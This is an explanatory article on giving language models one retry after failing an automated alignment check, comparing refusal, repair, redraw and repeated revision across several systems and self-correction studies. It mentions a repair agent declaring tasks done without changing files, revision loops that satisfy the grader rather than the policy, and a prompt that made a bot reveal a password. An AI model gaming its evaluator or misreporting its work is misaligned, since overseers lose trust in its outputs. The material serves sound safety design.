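# Giving a language model one chance to correct an output that fails an alignment check

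## How a single controlled retry works

A controlled retry gives a language model one chance to correct an answer that fails an automatic check. The operator of a chatbot or assistant adds a second program that scores every answer against written values or rules before the user sees it. If the score is too low, the system returns the answer to the model, usually with a note on what was wrong. It then scores the corrected answer and delivers either that answer or a safer response. The alternatives are to refuse at once, generate a new answer, or keep revising until an answer passes.

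The *generator* is the language model that writes the first answer and, if that answer fails evaluation, a corrected one. The *evaluator*, which scores or judges the answer, can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, the generator itself under a different prompt, or another model. A *draft* is an answer that the generator has written but the system has not yet delivered. The *alignment score* measures how well a draft meets the stated values, and a draft fails if it scores below the *alignment threshold*. The *retry limit*, which is one here, is the maximum number of drafts the system allows after the first. The *fallback* is what the system does if the retry also fails.

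"Alignment" here means how well one answer fits the operator's written policy, even if that policy is bad. It does not refer to the wider question of what goals a model has.

### One request, step by step

The Self-Alignment Framework Interface (SAFi), a small open-source project by IT director Nelson Amaya, is a documented example of the loop. One of its demonstration assistants teaches people about finance. The project's 2025 paper, *SAFi*, gives that assistant four weighted values: the client's best interest (0.4), prudence (0.2), transparency (0.2) and objectivity (0.2). The walk-through below uses those weights and follows the version of the loop in Amaya's June 2026 article, *The Five Faculties*. The request, drafts and scores are invented.

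A user has $10,000 saved and thirty years until retirement, and asks what to buy. The generator writes three sensible paragraphs about spreading risk, then suggests putting half the money into shares of Halden Semiconductors. The system holds this draft back.

The next step is to evaluate the draft. In SAFi, a separate language-model call marks the draft on each value from −1 (absolute violation) to +1 (perfect alignment), and the system combines these marks into an alignment score between 0 and 1. The example uses a simple formula that adds one to the weighted sum of the marks and halves the result.

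A = (1 + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / 2

Here wᵢ is the weight of value i, and sᵢ is the draft's mark on that value. The table gives the marks for the first draft and for two possible corrections.

| Value | Weight | First draft | Good correction | Weak correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's best interest | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Prudence | 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Transparency | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
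| Objectivity | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| **Alignment score** | | **0.32** | **0.82** | **0.46** |

The system first checks whether the draft breaks a *hard rule*, a prohibition that leads to refusal with no retry if broken. In SAFi, that means a mark of −1 on a value the operator has flagged as non-negotiable, and no mark here is that low. The system then compares the draft's score of 0.32 with the threshold, which SAFi sets at 0.5 by default. The draft fails, so the system starts its one rewrite.

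The generator now receives feedback that the draft recommends a single company to someone whose circumstances are mostly unknown, and that it should instead explain how individual shares differ from diversified funds. The generator then writes a new draft with the failed one included in its input, which makes the new draft a *revision*. If the system had only sent the original question again, the new draft would have been a *redraw*.

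The evaluator scores the revision the same way. If the generator has dropped the tip and explained the trade-off, the revision scores 0.82 and the user gets it without learning that there was an earlier answer.

Suppose instead that the revision drops the company's name but steers the user towards "the largest listed maker of car chips", which anyone can look up. This revision scores 0.46. No retries remain, and the project's two descriptions disagree about what happens next. In Amaya's post of 31 May 2026, *AI Alignment is a Systems Architecture Problem, Not a Prompt Problem*, the system halts after a second failure and sends the user a redirect message. In Amaya's June article, the system treats a low score as a soft signal of quality. It delivers the best draft, records the low score, and redirects only if a critical ethical violation remains.

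This user would get a polite refusal under the May rule and a thinly disguised stock tip under the June rule. The May rule requires an answer to meet the 0.5 threshold before it reaches the user. Under the June rule, the threshold only decides whether the generator gets a second attempt, so an answer can fail twice and still go out. Read literally, "best available" allows the system to deliver the first draft if the rewrite scored worse.

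### What the evaluator gets right and wrong

The loop depends on an evaluator that makes mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) provides formal terms for describing them. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a computable function that blocks or passes each output. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output that the generator can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Either soundness or permissiveness is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

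Real evaluators fall short on both counts, which gives four outcomes for any draft:

- **Bad draft caught.** The evaluator fails a draft that breaks the policy, as with the Halden tip.
- **False accept.** The evaluator passes a bad draft, and the user sees it.
- **False alarm.** The evaluator fails a good draft, for instance because it mistakes a history of a famous bankruptcy for a recommendation of the bankrupt company.
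- **Good draft passed.** The evaluator passes a draft that had nothing wrong with it.

SAFi's own tests contain a false accept. The project runs a tutoring assistant that must lead pupils to an answer without giving it. According to the project's notes in ecosyste.ms' *SAFi* entry, a user asked for 1+1 and the assistant's draft declined to tell them that 1+1=2, which gave away the answer in the wording of the refusal.

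Raising the threshold generally reduces false accepts but increases false alarms. A retry makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user may still get an answer where an outright block would have given none. But while a retry can turn a bad draft into a good one (the draft is *fixed*), it can also turn a good draft into a bad one (the draft is *corrupted*). *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine revision, subtracts the rate of harmful revisions from the rate of beneficial ones to measure the net effect.

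In a loop with a threshold, the generator can corrupt a good draft only after a false alarm, because good drafts that pass never go back to it. This protection is weaker when most drafts are good, because even a low false-alarm rate can then send many good drafts to the retry. If 100 of 1,000 first drafts are bad, an evaluator that catches 80% of bad drafts and wrongly fails 5% of good ones sends 80 bad drafts and 45 good ones to the retry, so more than a third of the corrections start from a good draft. If the generator fixes a share *q* of the bad drafts and corrupts a share *c* of the good ones, the net gain before the second evaluation is 80*q* − 45*c*. These numbers are illustrative, but in general the false-alarm rate matters more when bad drafts are rarer.

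### How SAFi came to have a retry

SAFi originally had no retry. In the 2025 paper's design, a language model called the Will read each draft and either approved it or flagged a violation. A violation ended the process, and the user got a rejection message. Approved answers went to the user, and a second model, the Conscience, then scored them in the background. A mathematical component, the Spirit, turned the scores into a running record and a coaching note for the next turn. A low score could therefore influence later answers but could not change the answer that received it.

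In the project's notes from January 2026, the Will rejects a bad draft, requests a retry, and blocks the response entirely if the retry fails. A post by Amaya on 12 February describes only approval or rejection, with scoring still done after delivery. By 31 May, the score itself triggers the rewrite. The example threshold is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and in June the scale runs from 0 to 1. The system now has to compute the score before delivery, so the user waits for what was a background audit in 2025.

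The evidence for SAFi mostly concerns the older design. The 2025 paper tested two assistants, one for finance and one for health, on 100 prompts each. The prompts were a mix of ordinary questions, off-topic questions, and "trap" questions meant to draw out forbidden advice. SAFi made the expected decision on 197 of 200 prompts. The same generator without SAFi, with all the rules in its system prompt, made it on 85 of 100 in finance and 91 of 100 in health, and most of its failures were on trap questions. For example, when a user on a $75,000 salary asked how much house they could afford, the generator without SAFi gave them a price range.

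That is decent evidence that a separate evaluator catches things a prompt does not. But the benchmark did not test retries. It scored only whether the system approved or blocked, and the design under test aborted on any violation. It also set the expected decision for each prompt, not for the draft the generator wrote, so the 197 is not a reliable count of drafts judged correctly. In a June article, Amaya claims a 30-point advantage on adversarial prompts. That is exactly the gap between SAFi's overall trap score in 2025 (97.5%) and the finance baseline (67.5%), which suggests that the article reuses the old result for a pipeline that now works differently.

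There are other reasons for caution. According to a notice on the June article, the "SAFi Marketing Agent", an AI agent running under SAFi, wrote it and a human editor reviewed it. The project is also very small, with 13 stars and two forks in January 2026 according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. SAFi is a useful example because its mechanism is fully described, but it provides little evidence that the mechanism works.

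### The same loop as a workflow

Conductor is an open-source engine for running multi-step software processes. Its documentation for *LLM with Guardrails* gives a complete loop with one repair, including the prompts. The evaluator returns a yes or no on compliance, a list of violations, and a repair instruction that must state specifically what to change. It does not use a numerical score.

Before any drafting, a pattern search looks for payment-card numbers, national identity numbers and common phrases for overriding a model's instructions, and a small model (GPT-4o mini) decides whether the policy permits the request. A larger model, GPT-4o, then writes a draft, which GPT-4o mini evaluates. If the draft fails, GPT-4o receives the policy, the failed draft and the repair instruction, and is told to apply the instruction exactly and change nothing else. GPT-4o mini evaluates the result. A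 second failure ends the workflow with a separate error code, so the operator can distinguish these cases from other refusals when counting them.

The documentation gives two reasons for stopping at one repair. A generator that cannot satisfy the policy will keep using tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) without producing a compliant text. And a long enough loop eventually produces a text that passes the evaluator without complying with the policy.

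After a successful repair, the workflow returns both the original draft, under "answer", and the corrected text, under "repairedAnswer". An application that reads only "answer" will show the user the draft that failed the check.

### What the generator sees

An operator can give the generator the score, the reason for it, the failed draft, or some combination of these. A score of 0.32 alone indicates that something was wrong, but not what. Conductor gives a specific instruction and no score. SAFi's descriptions also differ slightly on this point. The May post mentions "targeted coaching notes", while the June article refers to "the persona's coaching directive", which sounds more like a standing text for each assistant than a comment on one draft.

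Whether the retry prompt includes the failed draft determines whether the retry is a revision or a redraw. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* represents a generator as a function G(*u*, *r*) of a prompt *u* and a random seed *r*. A redraw keeps the prompt and changes the seed, so it can only produce something the generator might have written the first time. A revision adds the failed draft and the feedback to the prompt, which can make a compliant answer far more likely but can also lead the generator to repeat its mistake.

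*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured that tie in small models that write code, scoring the textual similarity of consecutive attempts on a scale where 1 means identical. Compared with a plain redraw, showing a model its failed program raised the similarity by 0.30 to 0.38, and raised the share of retries that nearly copied the previous attempt from 2–14% to 33–68%. This is a fault when a program has the wrong algorithm and needs a new start. But the Halden answer needs one paragraph removed, and an operator may well want the rest left alone, as Conductor's prompt requires.

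A failed draft can also contain useful material. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) found that text from failed mathematical submissions can improve a later answer, and that excerpts from the end of a draft helped more than excerpts of similar length from the beginning. The models were told to keep their submissions brief, and the experiment does not show that reusing a draft works better than starting over.

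A retry may sometimes help mainly because the model is told that its first attempt failed. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave an AI agent a second attempt at real Python bugs that it had failed to fix. Without any memory of the first attempt, the agent changed no source file in 30.9% of retries, and in 22 cases it declared the task done without having changed anything. With a transcript of the earlier attempt, it changed no source file in 13.8% of retries, and in only four cases did it declare the task done without changing anything. Every version with memory began with a line stating that the previous attempt had not passed, so that line, rather than the transcript, may explain some of the improvement. In one memory condition, the agent edited a relevant file more often than without memory (84.5% of retries against 67.4%), but when it did so, it succeeded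 at almost the same rate (46.4% against 44.3%). Although the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, it fits the view that a good part of the benefit of feedback comes from getting the generator to try again at all.

### Who evaluates the second draft

SAFi and Conductor each use one evaluator for both drafts. This holds the drafts to the same standard and makes SAFi's comparison of their scores meaningful, but any blind spot in the first evaluation remains in the second. Conductor's evaluator also writes the repair instruction, so the generator is told how to satisfy the evaluator, which is not always the same as meeting the policy's requirements.

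*Reflect* (2026), a research method for steering a model by written principles without retraining it, gives every role to one model. The model writes a draft with the principles in its context, evaluates and criticises the draft, then writes a final revision. The method ends there, whereas a controlled retry also evaluates the revision and can reject it.

Conductor gives the evaluator the policy and the draft but never the user's request, because a hostile request could contain instructions aimed at the evaluator. The repair step doesn't receive the request either, so neither step can check whether the answer still addresses the user's question. If GPT-4o repaired the Halden draft into two bland sentences about the value of saving, the workflow would probably pass them.

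### Which failures get no retry

Some failures are too serious for a second attempt, and a weighted score is a bad way to find them. If a draft gets −0.9 on objectivity and +0.5 on the other three values in the example, the formula yields 0.61. The draft passes comfortably, even though its objectivity mark is close to the worst possible. Hard rules exist to stop good marks from offsetting a bad one.

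Hard rules work only if something detects the breach reliably. Amaya's June article describes SAFi's hard rules as deterministic. The comparison with −1 is deterministic, but a language model assigns the score. Because −1 is the lowest possible score, a draft that gets a slightly higher one, such as −0.95, follows the ordinary path. The 2025 paper flatly prohibited recommending a stock by name, so under its rules the Halden draft would have ended in a rejection message. The example allowed a rewrite only because it left that rule among the weighted values.

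Other systems sort failures by severity. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about university policy, automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. It also refuses prohibited types of question with a fixed message before retrieving any documents or drafting an answer.

Conductor's documentation states more bluntly that a model that checks another model "is not a security control" and that hard rules belong in the pattern search. In the published workflow, however, the pattern search covers only the user's request, and only a language model checks the draft. To enforce an absolute ban on naming shares, an operator would have to add a second search for company names and ticker symbols, and run it on both the draft and the repaired version.

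## Refuse, repair once, draw again, or revise until it passes

Under hard rules, a few serious failures get no retry, and some operators allow no retry after any failure. Others allow one repair, discard the failed draft and sample a new one, or keep revising until a draft passes. These policies differ in whether the generator is given its failed draft and in how many further drafts the system allows. Operators can set the two independently, for example by allowing a single redraw, but defenders of each policy usually have one combination in mind.

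### Refuse at once

The assistant GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, decided to add an evaluator in July 2024, after adversarial testing exposed problems that the team did not think better prompts could solve. The team's decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), covers three designs: a separate language-model call for each rule, a single call with all the rules in one prompt, and a model with extra training on example answers. GDS chose the single call, which had tested well for accuracy and was faster and cheaper than separate calls.

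The GDS team considered two ways to handle a failure. The system could tell the user only that the answer had failed a check, or also say which check. The team chose the general message. The record doesn't list a retry as an option, and the team was working to the deadline of a live pilot, so the choice was hardly a considered rejection of retries.

The later design still withholds failed answers. According to the service's official record from October 2025, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, an answer reaches the user only after it passes the guardrails, and the system refuses to deliver an answer in which it detects personal data. The terms of use, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), state only that the system "aims to withhold the answer" in that case. The developer documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, shows that the evaluator returns the numbers of the rules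 that a draft broke. Those numbers would be enough for a basic repair note, but none of these documents describes the system sending such a note to the generator.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) accepts losing some answers because, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one when guidance is limited or a question is out of scope. This makes sense for a government service, since a wrong answer about tax or benefits can cost someone money, while a person who gets no answer can still search the website.

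NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chatbots, has an even simpler design. In the example in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a language model acts as the evaluator, reading the draft and answering yes or no to whether it is illegal, unethical or harmful. If the answer is yes, the user gets "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and the flow stops. By default, the toolkit also blocks the draft if the evaluator returns nothing. A reasoning model can use up its token allowance before giving a verdict, and the user then gets a refusal even though the evaluator found no fault with the draft. A second draft would not help, because the evaluator could run out of tokens again. NVIDIA advises operators to set a larger allowance.

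NVIDIA's longer sample prompt also requires the draft to be helpful and to answer the user's question. An operator who used it unchanged would send the same refusal for an unhelpful answer as for a harmful one. NVIDIA offers the prompts only as starting points, however.

The general case for refusing at once goes further than anything in these documents, because it treats a failed draft as evidence about the request. Suppose that 2% of requests are attempts to extract something forbidden, and that half of these produce a failing draft, compared with 4% of ordinary requests. About a fifth of failing drafts then come from attackers, ten times their share of all requests. A system that retries therefore gives extra attempts to a group with an unusually high share of people who want a bad answer.

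A retry also gives the evaluator another chance to miss a bad draft. Suppose an evaluator misses one bad draft in five, and an attack makes the generator write a bad draft every time. The attack succeeds 20% of the time with immediate refusal and 36% of the time with one retry.

The weakness of this case is that, in the same invented numbers, four-fifths of the failing drafts come from ordinary users, who each lose an answer that a second draft might have supplied. GDS took such losses seriously in 2024. The team planned to watch the false-alarm rate in particular, because false alarms would restrict what the service could do, and it was willing to tolerate some false accepts while the pilot was closed to the public.

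### Repair once

SAFi and Conductor both allow one repair. The argument for allowing it is that many failures affect only a small part of the output. The Halden draft, for example, contained three sensible paragraphs and one bad suggestion, and a refusal would have discarded the sensible paragraphs too.

Allowing only one correction limits both risk and delay. The evaluator has at most two chances to pass a bad draft, and the operator knows in advance the maximum number of model calls per answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users found an average of 10.7 seconds per answer acceptable but were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Doubling that time would push the wait past 21 seconds, but a retry would probably add less because it need not repeat the search for relevant guidance. Only users whose first draft failed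 would wait longer.

Some repairs do not need a language model. Guardrails AI's toolkit lets the operator choose what happens when a draft fails a particular check. According to *Error and Remediation*, the system can ask the model again with a note on what failed, correct the text by program, return nothing, or raise an error for the surrounding software to handle. It can also try the programmed correction first and ask the model only if the corrected text still fails. A program works well for adding a standard disclaimer but poorly for rewriting a sentence. In an example from Guardrails AI, a filter for offensive words turns "damn you!" into "you!".

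Another example from Guardrails AI sets the retry limit to one and shows, perhaps unintentionally, why a limit is useful. The user asks the model to make up a person and an email address, but the check forbids personal details, so the model can pass only by leaving out what the user asked for. When a request conflicts with a rule in this way, more retries mostly add cost.

A limit of exactly one repair is harder to justify, because if a first repair is worth trying, a second may be too. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, small code-writing models achieved only about half of their total gain from eight retries in the first two. But that experiment used program tests as the evaluator, and it is much harder for a bad answer to pass those than to satisfy a language model. The best reason to stop at one repair is that the evaluator is unreliable, and this reason weakens as the evaluator improves.

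### Draw again

The first reason to draw again is that a generator tends to copy its failed draft. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* calls this anchoring and argues that the harm it does depends on how bad the first attempt was.

Supporters of redraws also object to how researchers usually test revision. A model that revises its answer gets more attempts than a model that answers once, and extra attempts help even without revision. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven model calls, one for the first answer and two in each round for the criticism and the rewrite. The fair comparison is with a system that generates seven independent answers and picks the most common one.

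*Try Again, Don't Look Back* borrows the idea of a placebo and compares three groups of retries. The first gets only the original prompt, the second gets the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, and the third gets the failed program with the real test output. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of seeing the failed program, and the difference between the last two measures the value of the feedback. Without such controls, an operator could credit the feedback for a gain that came from simply trying again.

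Picking the most common answer works for mathematics, where many attempts can end in the same number, but not for a chatbot, because two good explanations of index funds will almost never have the same wording. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this problem. The generator writes a draft, and several copies of an evaluator judge it independently. If enough approve, the system delivers the draft. If not, the generator writes a new one from the original request, and repeats this until a draft gets enough votes. The generator never sees a failed draft, and the evaluators never see each other's verdicts. Watts and Sokol argue that this reduces the risk of "group think", in which agents that read each other's work build on the same mistake.

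Independence also lets the operator estimate the error rate. The operator collects a sample of drafts, labels each as good or bad, and measures how often the evaluator approves each kind. The operator can then use these rates and the relative prices of writing and evaluating a draft to calculate the cheapest combination of evaluators and required votes that meets a target error rate. No comparable method exists for revisions, because each revision depends on the draft and feedback before it, so rates measured on first drafts do not apply.

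This is a real advantage, but it depends on a strong assumption. Watts and Sokol can reduce the error rate as far as they like only if the answer that evaluators approve most often, out of everything the generator might write, is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when there are so many possible answers. Separate copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the evaluator approves a certain kind of bad answer 95% of the time, adding more copies will not help much.

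Redrawing works when the generator usually does the right thing and the first draft failed by chance. It is less useful when something in the request causes the failure, because the same cause affects every new draft.

### Revise until it passes

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) make the fullest case for repeated revision. They argue that most safety tools discard a bad output and then either start again or leave the user without an answer, which adds delay, uses more compute and wastes the evaluator's feedback. Their evaluator scores each draft from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, fairness and reliability. If a draft falls below the threshold, the system tells either the original generator or a separate model with extra safety training which qualities failed and why, then evaluates the revised draft.

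Verma and colleagues compared this with redrawing without feedback. The separate rewriting model brought 96.9% of failed drafts up to the threshold, compared with 49.1% for redrawing. They call this "convergence", a term that needs care because the same evaluator guided the rewriting and decided whether it had succeeded. Their tests allowed at most three rounds, so revision stopped after the third even if the draft still failed.

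Their results also somewhat weaken the case for refusing at once. Ambiguous prompts produced failing drafts more often than openly hostile ones, which the generator tended to refuse. If that holds generally, a failed draft is weaker evidence of the user's intentions than the argument for refusal assumes.

However, Verma and colleagues find that rewriting does little to improve transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which they call "structural" qualities. A generator that wrote an answer without using sources cannot add honest citations by revising it. For failures like this, they recommend changing the system, for example by giving the generator documents to draw on. Without such documents, a loop that repeatedly requires citations is likely to end in failure or invented references.

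Some methods of this kind don't send the generator a criticism. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called RAIN, in which the model scores its own draft. If the score is too low, the model goes back to an earlier point in the text and writes a different continuation, repeating this until the draft meets the standard. RAIN falls between a revision and a redraw because it keeps the opening of the failed draft and replaces the rest.

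The main objection to repeated revision is that the generator may learn to satisfy the evaluator without solving the problem. Conductor's documentation gives this as a reason to stop after one repair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) raises the same concern about a system in which one model proposes changes to another model's prompt and an evaluator reviews them. The system sends the reasons for each rejection back to the proposing model. This feedback lets the system improve, but the paper warns that it can also make a loop "converge on the grader rather than on the task".

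The system in that paper has two safeguards. First, it runs simple mechanical checks before the language-model evaluator, and if the evaluator rejects a change, it runs them again on the revised version. Second, it stops each loop after three attempts and then restores the last version of the prompt that worked. A chatbot can use the same checks and limit, but it usually has no earlier good answer to restore when someone asks a new question.

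### Three failures under each policy

Three drafts by the finance assistant from the earlier example can show how the policies differ. In the first, it explains index funds accurately but leaves out a required line stating that this is general information, not personal advice. In the second, it falsely tells the user that bond funds cannot lose money. In the third, it explains how to move money out of an elderly relative's account without the bank noticing, as the user asked.

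| Policy | Missing disclaimer | False claim | Help with a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | The user loses a good answer over one sentence | The user gets no answer, but no false information either | The user gets a standard refusal |
| Repair once | The generator adds the line | The generator corrects the claim if the feedback identifies it | The generator refuses, or gives vaguer help that might pass |
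| Draw again | The new draft may or may not include the line | The new draft is right if the error was a slip | The new draft is a refusal if the first was a rare lapse |
| Revise until it passes | Usually the same as one repair | The generator corrects the claim, or blurs it until it passes | Every round is another chance for harmful help to get through |

Refusing is hardest to defend when a good explanation lacks only the disclaimer. But this case is also a weak argument for a language-model retry, because a program can add the line with almost no computation and no risk to the rest of the answer. A redraw replaces the explanation with a different one that may leave out the same line. If the generator's instructions never mention the disclaimer, most redraws will probably fail too, and the operator should change the instructions.

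It is harder to decide whether to allow a retry for the false claim. The generator can correct it if the feedback states that bond funds can fall when interest rates rise. Feedback that only reports a factual error doesn't identify which sentence is wrong. After several rounds, the generator may produce "bond funds are widely considered safe", which is harder for an evaluator to fault and nearly as misleading. The generator could also delete the claim and tell the user that the answer is incomplete. That is close to the partial answer that GDS prefers to a misleading one, so the reasoning behind GOV.UK Chat does not rule out a retry.

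The best possible revision for the dangerous request is a refusal, which the system could have sent without another model call. A retry might produce a more considerate refusal, perhaps with advice on how to help a relative manage their money. But that benefit is small, and the generator might instead write a milder version of the same instructions that the evaluator passes. Redrawing is more reasonable if the generator seldom complies. Watts and Sokol tested a customer-service bot with a prompt designed to make it reveal a password, and it did so in 11 of 50 drafts, so most new drafts would have been safe. If a prompt works nearly every time, most new drafts will also be bad, and the evaluator will have to catch each one.

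An operator can use different policies for different failures. Guardrails AI, for example, lets the operator set a response for each check, and its documentation recommends raising errors in more complex applications so that the software can choose a response based on what went wrong. For these three cases, a sensible arrangement would have software add the disclaimer, allow one repair for the false claim, and refuse the dangerous request at once.

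This depends on the evaluator both detecting a failure and correctly identifying its type. If it flagged only the missing disclaimer in the draft about the relative's account, the system would add the disclaimer and deliver the instructions.

### Where the policies disagree

The choice between these policies depends largely on five questions that experiments can help to answer.

- Can a model repair its own draft without outside help? If the generator cannot recognise its own mistakes, asking it to look again is of little use, and the system needs either an evaluator with information that the generator lacks or a redraw.
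- Is accurate feedback enough? Conductor and RAIL Guard both assume that a generator that knows what is wrong can usually fix it. The anchoring argument suggests that the failed draft may hold the generator back even when the feedback is correct.
- Does revision make answers safer, or does it mainly raise their scores? An answer can also become safer by becoming useless, which an evaluator that looks only for harm would not notice.
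- What do more attempts let through? Every further draft is a chance to produce a good answer and a chance for the evaluator to pass a bad one. The balance depends on how often the generator fails on that particular request and how often the evaluator misses the failure.
- What does a retry cost? Revisions and redraws take time and money. A refusal is cheap for the operator, but its cost to the user depends on whether they can get the answer somewhere else.

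## Whether a model can correct itself without outside feedback

The easiest evaluator to set up is the generator itself. The operator only has to prompt it to review its draft and rewrite it if something is wrong, and doesn't need a second model, classifier or labelled examples. In this setup, which researchers call *intrinsic self-correction*, the model relies on its own judgement, without a test result, reported rule violation or human comment to show that the draft was bad.

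Most experiments on self-correction without outside feedback use mathematics, logic puzzles and quizzes. These have known answers, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a revision fixed and how many right answers it made wrong. Whether a model can remove harmful content from its own answers is a separate question, tested in other experiments.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

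The argument for intrinsic self-correction is that recognising a fault can be easier than avoiding it. Checking that a seating plan keeps two guests apart takes much less time than drawing up a plan that suits forty. A language model also writes its answer one token at a time and cannot go back to change earlier text, but on a second pass it has the whole draft in its input.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. The seating plan suggests that this can happen when a question is easier to check than to answer. On other questions, the gap in knowledge that causes a model's error also keeps the model from noticing it. For example, if a generator has learned that bond funds cannot lose money, it will put the claim in its draft and find nothing wrong with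 it on review.

Asking a model to find problems in its answer makes it more likely to change the answer, even if the answer had none. Huang and colleagues reason that, with a good prompt, the first answer should already be the best the model can give. Extra text that adds no information may then move the output away from that answer.

These two problems work in opposite directions. Blind spots leave bad drafts as they are, while pressure to reconsider spoils good ones.

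### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made the strongest early case that models can correct themselves. The model criticises and rewrites its own draft for up to four rounds, using prompts that include examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a specific change. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

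They also reported average scores by round for three of the tasks.

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program run faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Write a sentence containing a list of concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain for programs, just over half for the concept sentences, and a third for the reviews. A limit of one retry would therefore have kept much of the benefit on two of the three tasks.

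One of the largest improvements was in GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies, which went from 25.4% to 74.6%. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that they are the two sides of one head-to-head comparison. If so, a revision no better than the original would have scored about 50%, and the real advantage is about 25 percentage points, roughly half of what it seems.

Mathematics was the exception. Self-Refine added nothing to GPT-3.5's score on school maths problems and only 0.2 points to the scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT reported no problems in 94% of cases. ChatGPT had solved only 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, so even if all its objections were to wrong answers, it would have missed about three-quarters of its mistakes. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the model could correct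 some of them, and the gain rose to more than five points.

### What happened without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction on datasets where other researchers had reported large gains. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. The last column of the table below shows results for the same procedure, except that the system compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched.

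| Model and task | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense quiz | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, commonsense quiz | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama 2, commonsense quiz | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

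Revision lowered accuracy in every row. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Accuracy fell further on the commonsense quiz because the wrong options often look relevant, which makes a model more likely to switch to one when asked to reconsider. Changing the wording of the review prompt affected the size of the loss, but Llama 2's maths score still fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round with each of three prompts.

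The last column shows how correct labels inflated earlier results. A system that stops at the right answer never asks the model to revise a correct draft, so the model has no chance to make it wrong. On a multiple-choice test, the model also gets another guess after each error. The commonsense quiz has five options per question. Someone who kept GPT-3.5's correct answers and guessed at random among the untried options on the rest would reach 87.9% after two rounds without understanding the questions, compared with 89.7% for the "self-correcting" model. Huang and colleagues also point out that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model.

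Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in Self-Refine's result on writing sentences that must contain a list of concepts. The feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did, so the revision had instructions that the draft lacked. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 in the published results and from 53.0 to 61.1 in Huang and colleagues' rerun. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. For an operator, this means the written policy belongs in the generator's first prompt, because supplying it only at the retry is slower.

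### The conditions for success

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and found that many of the positive results came from tests that used correct answers or started from weak prompts. Excluding those tests, they judged that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone.

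They identified two situations in which correction works: when reliable outside feedback is available, and when developers train the model on large amounts of correction data. Without either, it works only on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. One of their examples is a request to name politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name with a separate, easier question.

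Kamoi and colleagues find that the main bottleneck is producing feedback, which matches the Self-Refine maths results. Models can generally use good feedback but struggle to produce it about their own work. Recognising errors is easier than avoiding them for some tasks, but not for most of those that researchers had tested.

They also note that many studies never compare revision with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of compute. Supporters of redraws raise the same objection. Most of the studies below compare the revised answer only with the first draft.

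### Newer tests

Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The models tested include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over models, Self-Refine raised scores by 5.3 points on school maths and 6.7 points on harder competition maths, whereas the 2023 experiments had found no improvement.

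That challenges the pessimistic view, but the effect depends heavily on the method. Another intrinsic method, RCI, gained 0.5 points on school maths but lost 5.3 on programming. Reflexion, which normally relies on outside tools, lost 18.8 points on school maths when the team ran it without them.

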